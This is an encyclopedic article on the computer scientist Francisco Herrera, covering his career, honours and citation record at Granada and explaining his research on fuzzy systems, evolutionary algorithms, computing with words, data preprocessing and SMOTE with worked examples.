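# Francisco Herrera: career, research and the DaSCI institute

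## Career at Granada, citation record and academy memberships

Francisco Herrera Triguero (born in 1966 in Jódar, in the Spanish province of Jaén) is professor of computer science and artificial intelligence at the University of Granada. He leads the university's research group on Soft Computing and Intelligent Information Systems (SCI2S). He founded the Andalusian Interuniversity Institute in Data Science and Computational Intelligence (DaSCI) and directed it until May 2026. His research covers fuzzy systems, evolutionary computation, data preparation for machine learning and, more recently, explainable and trustworthy AI.

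Much of this work belongs to computational intelligence, or soft computing, a family of methods that tolerate imprecision or imitate nature. Fuzzy systems reason with fuzzy sets, whose members belong to a degree between 0 and 1. A temperature of 24 °C can be "warm" to degree 0.6, whereas an ordinary set would either include it or exclude it. Evolutionary algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions over many generations by selecting the better ones, recombining them and making small random changes. Neural networks, loosely modelled on the brain, adjust the connections between many simple units until their outputs fit a set of examples. In a CV from about 2018, *Resumen Curriculum Vitae*, on the website of the Spanish army (Ejército de Tierra), Herrera also includes computing with words in this family of methods, meaning calculation with verbal judgements such as "good" or "very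 good".

### From mathematics to a chair in computer science

Herrera took a degree in mathematics at Granada in 1988, according to *Professor Francisco Herrera*, a biography from ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. He completed his doctorate in 1991. The University of Granada's staff record, *Francisco Herrera Triguero*, lists his thesis as *Problemas y algoritmos de programación entera difusa* ("Problems and algorithms of fuzzy integer programming") and his supervisor as José Luis Verdegay Galdeano.

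Ordinary integer programming finds the whole numbers x that maximise a quantity c·x, such as profit, subject to constraints of the form a·x ≤ b. For example, a haulage firm can buy three lorries or four but not three and a half, and it must stay within its budget. Fuzzy integer programming lets solutions exceed these limits to some degree. In a common formulation, each constraint has a tolerance t. A solution satisfies the constraint to degree 1 if a·x is at most b, to degree 0 if a·x is above b + t, and to degree 1 − (a·x − b)/t in between. With a budget of €100,000 and a tolerance of €20,000, a fleet that costs €105,000 satisfies the constraint to degree 0.75. The firm can calculate the best profit at each degree and decide how much overspending the extra profit is worth.

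Biographies disagree about the field of Herrera's doctorate. ADIA Lab calls it a Ph.D. in Mathematics, while DaSCI's profile page, *Francisco Herrera Triguero*, describes a doctorate in artificial intelligence from the Department of Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence. The university's record lists the topic, fuzzy integer programming, but no field. Either label is defensible, because the thesis applies fuzzy sets to a branch of mathematical optimisation.

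Herrera stayed in the same department and, by DaSCI's account, obtained a chair there in 2005. An older university page, University of Granada's *Francisco Herrera*, already names him as head of SCI2S. It lists interests including genetic fuzzy systems, data preparation, decision making with words, and bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations.

By about 2018, Herrera had supervised 42 doctoral theses and published more than 360 journal articles. *Francisco Herrera*, a biography from after November 2024 by the Spanish state-owned engineering company Isdefe, lists more than 60 theses and more than 700 articles. DaSCI's profile still lists 42 theses, and its publication count is also years old. The profile now records that Herrera's directorship of the institute ended in May 2026, but one paragraph still describes Herrera as director.

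The CV lists five co-authored scientific books, including *Genetic Fuzzy Systems* (2001), *Data Preprocessing in Data Mining* (2015) and two 2016 books on specialised kinds of classification, as well as a popular introduction to AI from 2014. Herrera was by then editor-in-chief of two journals. Elsevier's *Information Fusion* covers the combination of data or judgements from several sources, and Springer's *Progress in Artificial Intelligence* is backed by the Spanish and Portuguese AI associations. From 2011 to 2015 he also chaired a committee of Spain's national accreditation agency that assessed young PhD holders. He ran contracts for banks and for industrial firms such as Indra, Gamesa and Thales.

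### Prizes and academies

The honours up to 2017 in this table come from the CV. The source for 2019 is the Universidad de Granada's announcement, *El catedrático de la UGR Francisco Herrera toma posesión como miembro* (2019), and the source for 2023 is Isdefe.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | ECCAI Fellow | European federation of AI associations (ECCAI) |
| 2010 | National Informatics Prize (Aritmel) | Sociedad Científica Informática de España |
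| 2010 | Mamdani Prize for Soft Computing | European Centre for Soft Computing |
| 2013 | IFSA Fellow | International Fuzzy Systems Association |
| 2014 | Maimónides research prize | Andalusian regional government |
| 2017 | Medal of Andalusia | Andalusian regional government |
| 2019 | Full member | Royal Academy of Engineering of Spain |
| 2023 | Corresponding member | Cuban Academy of Sciences |

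According to DaSCI, the Aritmel jury recognised Herrera's contributions to soft computing and data mining and his part in building up research on them in Spain. Individual papers on fuzzy systems also won prizes from the International Fuzzy Systems Association and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Fuzzy Systems*. The University of Jaén gave Herrera its "Natural de Jaén" distinction, in 2014 according to his CV and in 2015 according to DaSCI's profile, and his home town of Jódar made him an honorary "favourite son" in 2017.

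Herrera entered the Royal Academy of Engineering on 21 May 2019, at a ceremony in Madrid. His inaugural speech was titled "Computational Intelligence: Intelligent Systems inspired by nature". According to the Universidad de Granada's summary, it began from the idea that people tend to associate the word "intelligence" with the human mind, although a broader conception includes other kinds of intelligent behaviour. The whole field is based on this broader conception. Ant colonies and evolving populations solve problems without thinking about them, and engineers can copy how they do it.

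Herrera is almost certainly not a member of Spain's Royal Academy of Sciences, although the heading of his ADIA Lab biography lists him as one. The text below the heading mentions only the Royal Academy of Engineering. In January 2024 he spoke at a joint session on AI held by the four royal academies of sciences, medicine, pharmacy and engineering. The Academy of Sciences' programme, Real Academia de Ciencias' *Inteligencia artificial* (2024), lists him as a full member of the engineering academy, and lists José Duato and Amparo Alonso Betanzos as members of its own. Isdefe's later biography also names Engineering as his only Spanish academy.

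### The Highly Cited Researchers list

Nearly every biography of Herrera mentions a place on the list of Highly Cited Researchers, which the data company Clarivate compiles each year from its citation database, Web of Science. Clarivate's *Evaluation and selection* (2025) describes the procedure. Analysts sort the articles and reviews from an eleven-year window (2014 to 2024 for the 2025 list) into 21 broad fields, mostly by journal. The top 1% by citations in each field and year count as Highly Cited Papers. The analysts match these papers to their authors with software and manual checks, and people with enough of them in one field become candidates. People whose highly cited papers are spread across several fields, with too few in any one, can enter through a separate Cross-Field category.

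A round of exclusions follows. Clarivate's *2026 Analysis* (2026) describes the main ones:

- Papers with more than 30 authors do not count, and neither do retracted papers.
- Analysts look for people who publish at an extreme rate for their field, and for extreme self-citation.
- They treat a researcher's influence as narrow if more than half of the citations come from co-authors.
- They favour original research over review articles, which on average collect four or five times as many citations.

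In 2026 the result was a list of 6,802 people, with 118 awards in Computer Science and 169 in Engineering.

DaSCI places Herrera on the list from 2014 to 2020, and Isdefe extends the run to 2024, in both Computer Science and Engineering. A Universidad de Granada announcement on the 2017 list also has him in both fields, and adds that he and a Granada colleague, Enrique Herrera-Viedma, were the only researchers from Spain to appear in more than one. Universidad de Granada (2018) reports both fields again for 2018, as does the university's annual report, *Memoria Académica 2024-2025*, in its table for 2024.

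The evidence for Herrera's 2025 listing comes from a page about another researcher, Parke's *Javier Del Ser, researcher in Artificial Intelligence at TECNALIA and EHU* (2025), published by the Basque technology parks. It reports that Del Ser and Herrera were the only two scientists in Spain listed in Computer Science. The latest list came out on 18 November 2026. The next day, the university's news service announced that four Granada researchers were on it, in Canal UGR's *La Universidad de Granada sitúa a cuatro investigadores entre los más citados* (2026). *La Universidad de Granada sitúa a cuatro investigadores entre los más influyentes* (2026), from the local news site Granada es Noticia, lists Nicola Bellomo in Mathematics, Herrera in Computer Science, and Francisco Liébana-Cabanillas and Francisco B. Ortega in the Cross-Field category.

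Herrera has thus appeared on thirteen consecutive lists, from 2014 to 2026, although Isdefe's biography is the only source for 2021 to 2023. He no longer held the Engineering award by 2026, but this means little because Clarivate compiles each list anew from a moving window. Clarivate's FAQ page, *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026), states that a researcher who misses the criteria in a given year has not been "removed".

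Clarivate acknowledges in *Evaluation and selection* that there is no agreed concept of exceptional research performance, and that a different formula would put a different, though probably overlapping, set of names on the list. It keeps the exact thresholds secret to discourage people from gaming them, so outsiders cannot recompute the list. It also acknowledges that the list is "very male-heavy", which it attributes to biases in scholarly publishing as a whole.

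Gaming is a problem for any prestigious measure. Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025) reported that Clarivate had left out about 2,400 people in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, and that the test for extreme publication rates alone ruled out 432 potential awards. Clarivate stresses that exclusion on that ground is not a finding of misconduct. It
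 dropped mathematics from the list for two years because citation rates in the field are so low that a small network of colleagues citing one another can displace more influential researchers. Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* reported that when the field returned in 2025, Clarivate also applied its exclusion rules more comprehensively.

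These limits of the measure apply to everyone on the list. Herrera is on the 2025 and 2026 lists, after the stricter screening. A more basic limit is that citations, even when nobody games them, record only use by other academics. The University of Hong Kong's library points out in *Evolving Benchmarks* that research can also affect the economy, society or the environment. A citation list does not measure these effects.

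### Citation counts and world rankings

Raw citation totals for Herrera vary even more than the lists do, since they depend on the database as well as the date.

| Date | Biography | Database | Citations | h-index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 2018 | Ejército de Tierra | Web of Science | over 24,000 | 81 |
| About 2018 | Ejército de Tierra | Google Scholar | over 58,000 | 119 |
| Undated | ADIA Lab | Google Scholar | over 130,000 | 173 |
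| After November 2024 | Isdefe | Google Scholar | over 180,000 | 196 |

The first two rows give Herrera's citation counts from two databases at the same point in time. Google Scholar counts citations from almost any scholarly document it can find online, including theses and preprints, while Web of Science uses a curated selection, mainly of journals. The gap tends to be wide for computer scientists because they publish a great deal at conferences and online. Herrera's Google Scholar count is about 2.4 times his Web of Science count. Citation counts for two researchers are therefore comparable only if they come from the same database.

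The h-index is the largest number h such that an author has h papers with at least h citations each. It differs by a factor of about 1.5 between the same two rows, less than the total does, because it doesn't count a paper's citations beyond h. An h-index of 196 guarantees only 196 × 196 = 38,416 citations. The other 140,000 or so in Isdefe's figure are citations beyond the first 196 to each of those papers, plus all citations to Herrera's other papers. A very popular paper, such as his 2019 survey of explainable AI, can add thousands of citations to the total but at most one point to the h-index.

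Herrera's CV also lists 36 papers from 2007 to 2017 in the top 1% for citations, a figure that is harder to inflate by choice of database. Even as a share of all the articles he had published in his career at the time, just over 360, that is roughly one in ten, compared with one in a hundred for an average author.

On 7 May 2024, the Universidad de Granada's *El Ranking Research.com de 2024 incluye a 82 investigadores de la UGR* (2024) reported that the website Research.com had ranked Herrera 11th in the world and first in Spain in computer science. A day later, DaSCI's *Francisco Herrera and Enrique Herrera, among the world’s most highly regarded scientists* (2024) put him second in the world. Both pages put Enrique Herrera at 116th, so they clearly describe the same ranking. The figure of 11th is much more credible, because Isdefe's biography puts Herrera 10th that November. The second-place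 figure may come from misreading "11" as the Roman numeral II, but that is a guess.

Research.com ranks people by D-index, which is an h-index restricted to work in one discipline, according to a news item on the 2026 edition from INESC-ID, a Portuguese research institute. Every co-author of a paper gets full credit for it. A database by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and three colleagues, built on the citation index Scopus, includes a measure that divides the credit, so a paper with four authors counts as a quarter of a paper for each of them. DaSCI reported that this database placed Herrera among the top 300 in artificial intelligence and image processing. That could include 11th place, and the two rankings also divide up the sciences differently. But dividing the credit tends to lower the rank of anyone who publishes mainly in teams, as most computer scientists do.

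## Fuzzy systems and evolutionary computation

Herrera's doctoral thesis used fuzzy sets to soften the limits in an optimisation problem. From the 1990s he used them mainly in rules that control machines or classify data, and in calculations with verbal ratings. He also studied evolutionary algorithms, both to find good fuzzy rules and for their own sake.

### How a fuzzy rule produces an output

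A typical fuzzy rule is "if the room is warm, then cool a little". Each word in it needs a membership function, which gives the word's degree for every possible measurement. Suppose that "warm" has degree 0 at 21 °C, climbs in a straight line to 1 at 26 °C and falls back to 0 at 31 °C. "Comfortable" falls from 1 to 0 between 21 and 26 °C, and "hot" climbs from 0 to 1 between 26 and 31 °C. Three rules are then enough to run an air conditioner:

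- If the room is comfortable, leave the cooling off (0% power).
- If the room is warm, cool a little (30% power).
- If the room is hot, cool hard (100% power).

At 24 °C the room is warm to degree 0.6 and comfortable to degree 0.4, so two rules apply at once. The controller averages their outputs, weighted by these degrees: 0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 30% = 18% power. At 25 °C the same calculation gives 24%. The power changes smoothly with temperature, whereas an ordinary rule would make it jump from 0% to 30% at some threshold. If a rule has two conditions, such as "warm and humid", its weight is commonly the smaller of the two degrees.

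Herrera's *Genetic fuzzy systems* (2008) describes this kind of weighted average as the most used method in practice. Some systems replace a rule's verbal conclusion with a formula, such as one that raises the power setting in a straight line with temperature. A few such rules can closely approximate a complicated curve, but they are harder to read than verbal ones.

### Breeding fuzzy rules

An engineer can write three rules by hand, but ten measurements, each described by one of five words, give 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) possible combinations of conditions. A genetic fuzzy system uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose the rules or the membership functions that define the words.

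In a 2008 review, Herrera traced the combination of fuzzy systems and evolutionary computation to four papers published by other people in 1991. He came to the field soon afterwards, developed several methods and co-wrote its first general textbook. By October 2007, a Web of Science search found 1,241 papers on the subject, and Herrera had co-written two of the ten most cited.

One of the 1991 papers, by Thrift, shows how a set of rules can become a chromosome, the string that the algorithm breeds. Add humidity to the example above, with the words "dry", "normal" and "humid". Three words for temperature and three for humidity make a table with nine cells. Each cell holds a digit: 1 for cooling off, 2 for a little, 3 for hard and 0 for no rule. Read row by row, the table becomes a string such as 112223333. There are 4⁹ = 262,144 such strings, and the algorithm searches them as follows:

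1. It generates a population of random strings.
2. It turns each string back into rules, tries them on example data and gives the string a score, called its fitness. The score could depend on how far the rules' power settings are from those of a skilled operator.
3. It picks parents at random, favouring strings with high scores.
4. It cuts two parents at the same point and joins the start of one to the end of the other. Cutting 112223333 and 101230333 after the fourth digit gives the child 112230333.
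5. It occasionally changes a digit at random, then returns to step 2 with the new population.

In another of the 1991 papers, Karr kept the rules fixed and evolved the membership functions. The chromosome then lists the corners of each triangle, such as 21, 26 and 31 for "warm".

Each of Thrift's strings contains a complete set of rules, which researchers call the Pittsburgh approach. Its advantage is that the score measures how well the rules work together. But the strings get long, and a good rule can disappear because it shares a string with bad ones. In the Michigan approach, each chromosome is a single rule and the whole population forms the rule set. Rules earn credit when the system performs well, so the system can learn while it operates. But the rules compete for survival even though they have to cooperate. Early versions favoured rules that collected a lot of reward, which let overly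 general rules spread. Later versions favour rules that predict their reward accurately.

Iterative rule learning also uses one rule per chromosome, but it keeps only the best rule from each run and then starts again. This keeps each search small, but no run tests how well the final rules work together. Herrera and Óscar Cordón addressed this in 1997 by adding two stages. After learning candidate rules one at a time, their method used a second genetic algorithm to select a subset that worked well together, and then tuned the membership functions.

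Tuning makes a system more accurate but can make it less readable. An earlier method by Herrera, Manuel Lozano and José Luis Verdegay tuned the membership functions separately for every rule. "Warm" could then peak at 25 °C in one rule and 28 °C in another, so a person reading the rules would no longer know what the word meant.

The number of rules also matters, because hundreds of them are hard to check. Hisao Ishibuchi and colleagues evolved strings of 0s and 1s that marked which rules to drop and which to keep. Their fitness score rewarded correct classifications and penalised extra rules. The designer must then decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. Multi-objective algorithms instead return a range of systems, none of which has both fewer rules and higher accuracy than another. One might have five rules and classify 85% of cases correctly, another twelve rules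 and 90%, and the designer can choose after seeing both.

Herrera acknowledged in 2008 that, in this trade-off, accuracy was easy to define but readability lacked a good measure. Researchers mostly judged readability by counting rules and conditions, so a list of five short rules could score well even if its definitions of "warm" were baffling. He called for better measures well before explainability became a main aim of his research.

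### Searching over real numbers

Tuning a membership function means searching over decimal numbers. Early genetic algorithms were poorly suited to this because they coded everything in 0s and 1s. *Tackling Real-Coded Genetic Algorithms* (Herrera, Lozano and Verdegay, 1998) reviewed the problems with binary coding. A hundred variables between −500 and 500, with six decimal places each, need a string of 3,000 bits. Neighbouring numbers can also have very different codes. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so all four bits differ.

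A real-coded genetic algorithm stores the numbers themselves. It then needs a new way to combine parents, because swapping numbers between them creates no new values. Larry Eshelman and David Schaffer proposed blend crossover (BLX-α) in 1993. If the parents' values for some variable are c_min and c_max, a distance I apart, the child's value is a random number drawn uniformly from

c_min − αI to c_max + αI.

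If the parents' values are 2 and 6, α = 0.5 extends the interval between them by half its length on each side, so the child's value can lie anywhere from 0 to 8. It is as likely to fall outside the parents' values as between them. Herrera and colleagues regarded this as the balance between exploring new values and exploiting known ones.

The choice of α affects how much variance the population keeps. If the algorithm picks parents at random from a large population with variance σ², the children's variance is σ² × (1/2 + (1 + 2α)²/6). With α = 0, this is two thirds of σ². After ten generations, less than 2% of the original variance is left, even without selection, and the search may have stalled far from the best solution. With α = 0.5, the variance grows by a sixth per generation. It stays constant when α is about 0.37, but selection also reduces variance, so a somewhat higher value makes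 sense.

Herrera, Lozano and Verdegay (1994) proposed a rival method in *The use of fuzzy connectives to design real-coded genetic algorithms*. They built crossovers from the formulas that fuzzy logic uses for "and", "or" and compromises between them. "And" gives a child at or below the lower parent, and "or" gives one at or above the higher parent. On a scale from 0 to 10, the Hamacher version of these formulas turns parents of 2 and 6 into children of about 1.8 and 6.4, plus two children from the compromise formulas.

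The 1998 paper compared 20 real-coded algorithms and one binary algorithm on three standard test functions with 25 variables each. The aim was to get as close as possible to each function's minimum, which is 0. Each algorithm had a population of 61 and ran five times for 5,000 generations. For six of the algorithms, the table gives the average of the best values found in the five runs.

| Algorithm | Smooth bowl | Curved valley | Many local dips |
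| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 19 | 0.078 |
| Blend, α = 0 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 31 | 0.0074 |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 4.2 × 10⁻²³ | 39 | 0.0039 |
| Linear | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 20 | 0.034 |
| Fuzzy, minimum and maximum | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 27 | 0.011 |
| Fuzzy, Hamacher | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Linear crossover creates three children on the line through the parents and keeps the best two. Herrera and colleagues concluded that most real-coded algorithms were better than the binary one. They ranked blend crossover (particularly with α = 0.5), linear crossover and the minimum-and-maximum version of their own method as the best crossovers.

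This summary is fair for two of the functions. Blend crossover with α = 0.5 had the best final result of all 21 algorithms on the bowl and the function with many dips. But on the curved valley it beat only four algorithms, and only three of the 20 real-coded algorithms clearly beat the binary one. The Hamacher version had the best result there by a wide margin but did worse than the binary algorithm on the other two functions. Five runs without a statistical test are also weak evidence for small differences. The five real-coded algorithms in the table use the same mutation method, so the comparison between their crossovers is reasonably fair, but some of the other algorithms changed both crossover and mutation.

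In *A Taxonomy for the Crossover Operator for Real-Coded Genetic Algorithms*, Herrera, Lozano and Sánchez later grouped crossover operators by how they generate a child's values and tested representatives of each group.

### Calculating with words

Suppose four interviewers rate a job candidate on a seven-word scale: terrible (s0), very poor (s1), poor (s2), fair (s3), good (s4), very good (s5) and excellent (s6). Their ratings are fair, good, good and excellent. The average of 3, 4, 4 and 6 is 4.25, for which the scale has no word. Earlier methods chose the nearest word, "good", and discarded the remaining 0.25.

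*A 2-tuple fuzzy linguistic representation model for computing with words* (Herrera and Martinez, 2000) presents a model to prevent this loss of information by writing the result as a pair, or 2-tuple. If β is the average, the pair is (s_i, a), where i is β rounded to the nearest whole number and a = β − i. The remainder a is at least −0.5 and less than 0.5. The candidate above gets (s4, 0.25), or "good, and a bit more". A rival with four ratings of "good" gets (s4, 0). Rounding alone would tie the two candidates, but the pairs rank the first one higher.

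Adding i and a gives back β exactly, so the pair contains the same information as the decimal number 4.25, and nothing is lost if the result goes into another calculation. The advantage of the pair is that panel members who answered in words get an answer in words. The idea became popular. Martínez and Herrera (2012), in *An overview on the 2-tuple linguistic model for computing with words*, counted 656 citations of the original paper on Google Scholar by March 2012 and found that most applications were in decision making.

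The 2-tuple linguistic model, which represents a value as a word plus a remainder a, also proved useful in genetic fuzzy systems. Rafael Alcalá and colleagues used it to tune triangular membership functions by shifting each one sideways, with a setting the size of the shift. If neighbouring words are 5 °C apart, a = 0.2 moves "warm" by 1 °C, from (21, 26, 31) to (22, 27, 32). The chromosome then holds one number per word instead of three, and "warm" keeps its shape. This is a good compromise between accuracy and readability, provided that all the rules share the same shifted word.

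A more serious objection is that averaging the positions 3, 4, 4 and 6 assumes that each step on the scale is the same size. But an interviewer may feel that "excellent" is much further above "very good" than "good" is above "fair". Martínez and Herrera acknowledge that the basic model was designed for a single set of evenly and symmetrically spaced words, and review extensions for unbalanced scales.

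Other researchers worked on the same problem. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Linguistic Computational Model Based on 2-Tuples and Intervals*, credit Wang and Hao with a version for unevenly spaced words and add one based on intervals. Dong, Xu and Yu (2009), in *Computing the numerical scale of the linguistic term set*, generalised both the original model and Wang and Hao's by giving each word its own number. If "excellent" counts as 8 while the other words keep their positions, the first candidate's ratings become 3, 4, 4 and 8, and the average rises to 4.75, closer to "very good" (5) than to "good" (4). The choice of numbers can therefore change the verdict, and somebody has to justify it, because the extensions make the spacing explicit but can't make it objective.

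Experts may also use scales of different lengths. Martínez and Herrera describe a method that converts ratings from one scale to another proportionally. The middle word of a three-word scale, at position 1 out of 2 (counting from 0), becomes position 2 out of 4 on a five-word scale. Some positions on a five-word scale have no exact match on a seven-word scale, because one has four steps and the other six. The solution is a common scale of 13 words, which has 12 steps, the least common multiple of four and six.

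In all these models an expert still has to pick one word. In 2012 Rosa Rodríguez, Luis Martínez and Herrera introduced hesitant fuzzy linguistic term sets, which allow an answer such as "between good and very good". The model stores this answer as the set {good, very good}, and "at least good" as {good, very good, excellent}. The words in a set must be next to each other on the scale, so the lowest and highest words define it, and a computer can calculate with them as the ends of an interval.

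A hesitant set records an interviewer's indecision, which the 2-tuple model loses. If one interviewer says "good" and another says "very good", the 2-tuple average is halfway between the two words. A single interviewer who can't decide between them would end up at the same point if the model had to reduce the answer to a number. In the basic version of hesitant sets, however, every word has equal weight, so an interviewer who leans towards "very good" cannot express that.

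### Too many algorithms inspired by nature

In 2008 Herrera also criticised papers in his own field that generated fuzzy rules with a fashionable new algorithm and reported very good results, but never compared the algorithm with established genetic algorithms that used the same coding. In his view, a new algorithm needs a justification, such as greater speed, accuracy or readability.

Molina, Poyatos and four colleagues, with Herrera as last author, extended the criticism to the whole field in *Comprehensive Taxonomies of Nature- and Bio-inspired Optimization* (2020). They classified 361 algorithms, whose sources of inspiration included whales, football leagues, black holes and zombies. Almost half imitated the collective behaviour of animals, and about a fifth imitated physics or chemistry. They then classified the same algorithms again, this time only by how each one generates new candidate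 solutions, regardless of its metaphor.

The two classifications were largely unrelated. Of two algorithms based on dolphins, one combined solutions and the other moved them towards the best one found. Algorithms based on gravity and on African buffalo both closely resembled particle swarm optimisation, a 1995 method in which each candidate solution is pulled towards the best point it has visited and the best point any candidate has found. Of the 361 algorithms, 52% moved solutions towards the best one in a similar way.

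Without their metaphors, 122 of the algorithms (34%) could pass for variants of six classical ones:

| Classical algorithm | Variants |
| --- | --- |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 57 |
| Differential evolution | 24 |
| Genetic algorithms | 24 |
| Ant colony optimisation | 7 |
| Artificial bee colony | 7 |
| Simulated annealing | 3 |

Molina and colleagues write that more than half of the algorithms are minor versions of particle swarms, differential evolution or genetic algorithms, but their own count is 105 out of 361, or 29%. They may have confused variants with the larger group that shares a general search mechanism. Even 29% is damaging for a field in which papers routinely present each new metaphor as a new method. However, Molina and colleagues judged the remaining 239 algorithms different enough to count as proposals in their own right.

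An algorithm that differs from others is not necessarily useful, and classifying algorithms by design does not show which ones perform well. Molina and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers pay more attention to an algorithm's behaviour than to its inspiration, apply existing algorithms to more problems, and enter competitions where others can check how well their algorithms work.

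## Data preprocessing and the comparison of algorithms

A learning algorithm takes its data as given, so gaps, errors and lopsided samples end up in the model. Data preprocessing means cleaning, reducing or rebalancing the data before a model learns from them. Herrera wrote a textbook on the subject with Salvador García and Julián Luengo, *Data Preprocessing in Data Mining* (2015). The main tasks are as follows:

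- Records often lack values, such as a blood pressure that nobody measured. Analysts can drop these records or estimate the gaps from similar patients.
- Noise means wrong values or labels. A filter can remove an example if its closest neighbours all belong to a different class.
- Discretisation turns numbers into categories, such as ages into age bands, because some algorithms accept only categories.
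- Feature selection removes columns of the table that don't help the prediction.
- Example selection (or instance selection) removes rows.
- Rebalancing adds examples of a rare class or removes examples of a common one.

### Choosing which examples to keep

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores all its examples and gives each new case the class of the most similar one. This is slow with a large dataset, and one mislabelled example can cause errors for new cases near it. In 2003 José Ramón Cano, Herrera and Manuel Lozano used evolutionary algorithms to choose a small set of examples to keep. A dataset of 1,000 examples has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, too many to try them all.

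Each candidate solution is a string of 1,000 bits, in which 1 means "keep this example" and 0 means "remove it". The algorithm breeds these strings much as it breeds fuzzy rules, but scores them differently. To score a string, it classifies every training example by its nearest neighbour among the kept examples, excluding the example itself. The score is the average of the percentage of examples classified correctly and the percentage removed.

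Cano, García and Herrera (2008) used a population of 50 strings in *Evolutionary prototype selection evaluated with a data complexity measure* and stopped the search after 10,000 evaluations. They scored each string as α × accuracy + (1 − α) × reduction, with α set to 0.5. A string that keeps 10% of the examples and classifies 90% correctly scores (90 + 90)/2 = 90, while one that keeps 40% and classifies 94% correctly scores (94 + 60)/2 = 77.

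Equal weights are a strong assumption, because they count a point of accuracy the same as a point of reduction. A string that keeps 1% of the examples and reaches 82% accuracy would score 90.5, beating both strings above. That may suit a device with little memory, but a hospital would want a larger α. At α = 0.9, the string with 94% accuracy beats the one with 90%, by 90.6 to 90.

The 2003 study compared four evolutionary algorithms with older selection methods that follow fixed rules. Its datasets included three with more than 5,000 examples. Cano, Herrera and Lozano concluded that the evolutionary algorithms removed more examples and produced more accurate classifiers. However, the evolutionary algorithms needed more computing time, because each of their thousands of evaluations required classifying the whole training set.

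In the 2008 work, Cano and colleagues therefore tested when evolutionary selection justifies its extra running time, comparing it with two older methods. Condensed nearest neighbour keeps the examples needed to classify the rest, and edited nearest neighbour removes examples that disagree with their neighbours. Evolutionary selection improved accuracy when the classes overlapped a lot. When the classes were further apart, it still shrank the dataset but did not clearly improve accuracy. This makes sense because misleading examples do the most damage where classes overlap.

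Their measure of overlap extends Fisher's discriminant ratio, which for one feature and two classes is

f = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

where μ is a class's mean and σ² its variance. If a blood test averages 5 in healthy patients and 9 in sick ones, with a variance of 1 in each group, f is 16/2 = 8. If the sick average only 6, f drops to 0.5 and the test is a poor guide.

### Rare classes and SMOTE

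If a dataset has 990 healthy patients and 10 sick ones, a classifier that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate but finds none of the sick patients. *SMOTE for Learning from Imbalanced Data* (Fernández, García and colleagues, 2018) describes how Nitesh Chawla ran into this problem as a graduate student in 2000. His decision tree for detecting cancerous pixels in mammograms was about 97% accurate, but labeling every pixel "not cancerous" would have been 97.68% accurate.

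An easy remedy is to copy the rare cases until they are as common as the others. But a decision tree can then draw tiny regions around the copied cases and fail to recognise unseen rare cases. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) proposed creating new rare cases instead. The method, whose full name is Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, takes a rare case, finds its nearest neighbours among the other rare cases (five by default), picks one at random, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them. In the paper's mammography tests, heavy copying produced much larger trees than SMOTE, and these trees were worse at recognising the rare class.

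For example, if a rare case has the values (6, 4) and a neighbour has (4, 3), the difference is (−2, −1). With a random number of 0.5, the new case is (6, 4) + 0.5 × (−2, −1) = (5, 3.5). The text of the 2018 review describes new cases on the line between the two points, but its pseudocode draws a separate random number for each feature. With 0.5 and 0.2, the new case would be (5, 3.8), which is not on the line. The pseudocode can therefore put a new case anywhere in the rectangle that has the two points at opposite corners.

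Herrera's group did a great deal of work on SMOTE, though he did not invent it. The 2018 review he wrote with Chawla and two Granada colleagues counted more than 85 extensions and classified them by seven design choices, such as which rare cases to start from and whether to filter the results. Herrera and co-authors developed several of the extensions. SMOTE-IPF removes noisy examples after the new ones have been added, and MLSMOTE handles examples with several labels. A later one, *FW-SMOTE* (Maldonado, Vairetti and colleagues, 2021), gives features different weights.

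The group's comparisons may be more useful than its variants. Luengo, Herrera and two colleagues found in 2011 that the overlap between classes predicted a classifier's performance better than the degree of imbalance did. If the classes are far apart, even 10 sick patients among 1,000 are easy to find. In 2012 López, Herrera and two colleagues compared resampling with cost-sensitive learning and judged them equally good. Cost-sensitive learning leaves the data unchanged and penalizes errors on the rare class more heavily.

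Fernández and colleagues also noted that SMOTE can't repair regions where rare and common cases mix, and that it has hardly any effect on most classifiers when there are very many features. They warned that when there are few rare cases, a single error can change a test result a lot. To address this, they suggested a method Herrera had helped to develop, which puts similar examples into different test groups so that every group covers all regions of the data.

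### Evidence against rebalancing

Rebalancing raises the probability a model predicts for the rarer class. In the example above, the odds of being sick are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. If copying sick patients makes the classes equal in size, the odds in the training data become 1 to 1, so an otherwise perfect model multiplies every patient's odds by 99. A patient with a true risk of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, which the model turns into 99 to 19, a predicted risk of 84%. SMOTE doesn't follow this calculation exactly, because its new cases aren't copies, but it also raises the predicted risk.

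Rebalancing finds more sick patients because a predicted risk of 50% now corresponds to a true risk of 1%, so the model flags everyone whose true risk is above 1%. A doctor could get the same result from the original model by lowering the threshold from 50% to 1%, and the probabilities would remain correct.

Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) collected the evidence on this point in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*. They cite a 2022 study of logistic regression by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, in which SMOTE and two simpler kinds of resampling made the models strongly overestimate risk. Resampling did not improve how the models ranked patients by risk, and moving the classification threshold balanced false positives and false negatives just as well. A 2026 study by Andersen and colleagues of ten clinical datasets, with more than 600,000 patients, also found that resampling made the probabilities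 less accurate, with no systematic improvement in distinguishing patients who had the outcome from those who did not.

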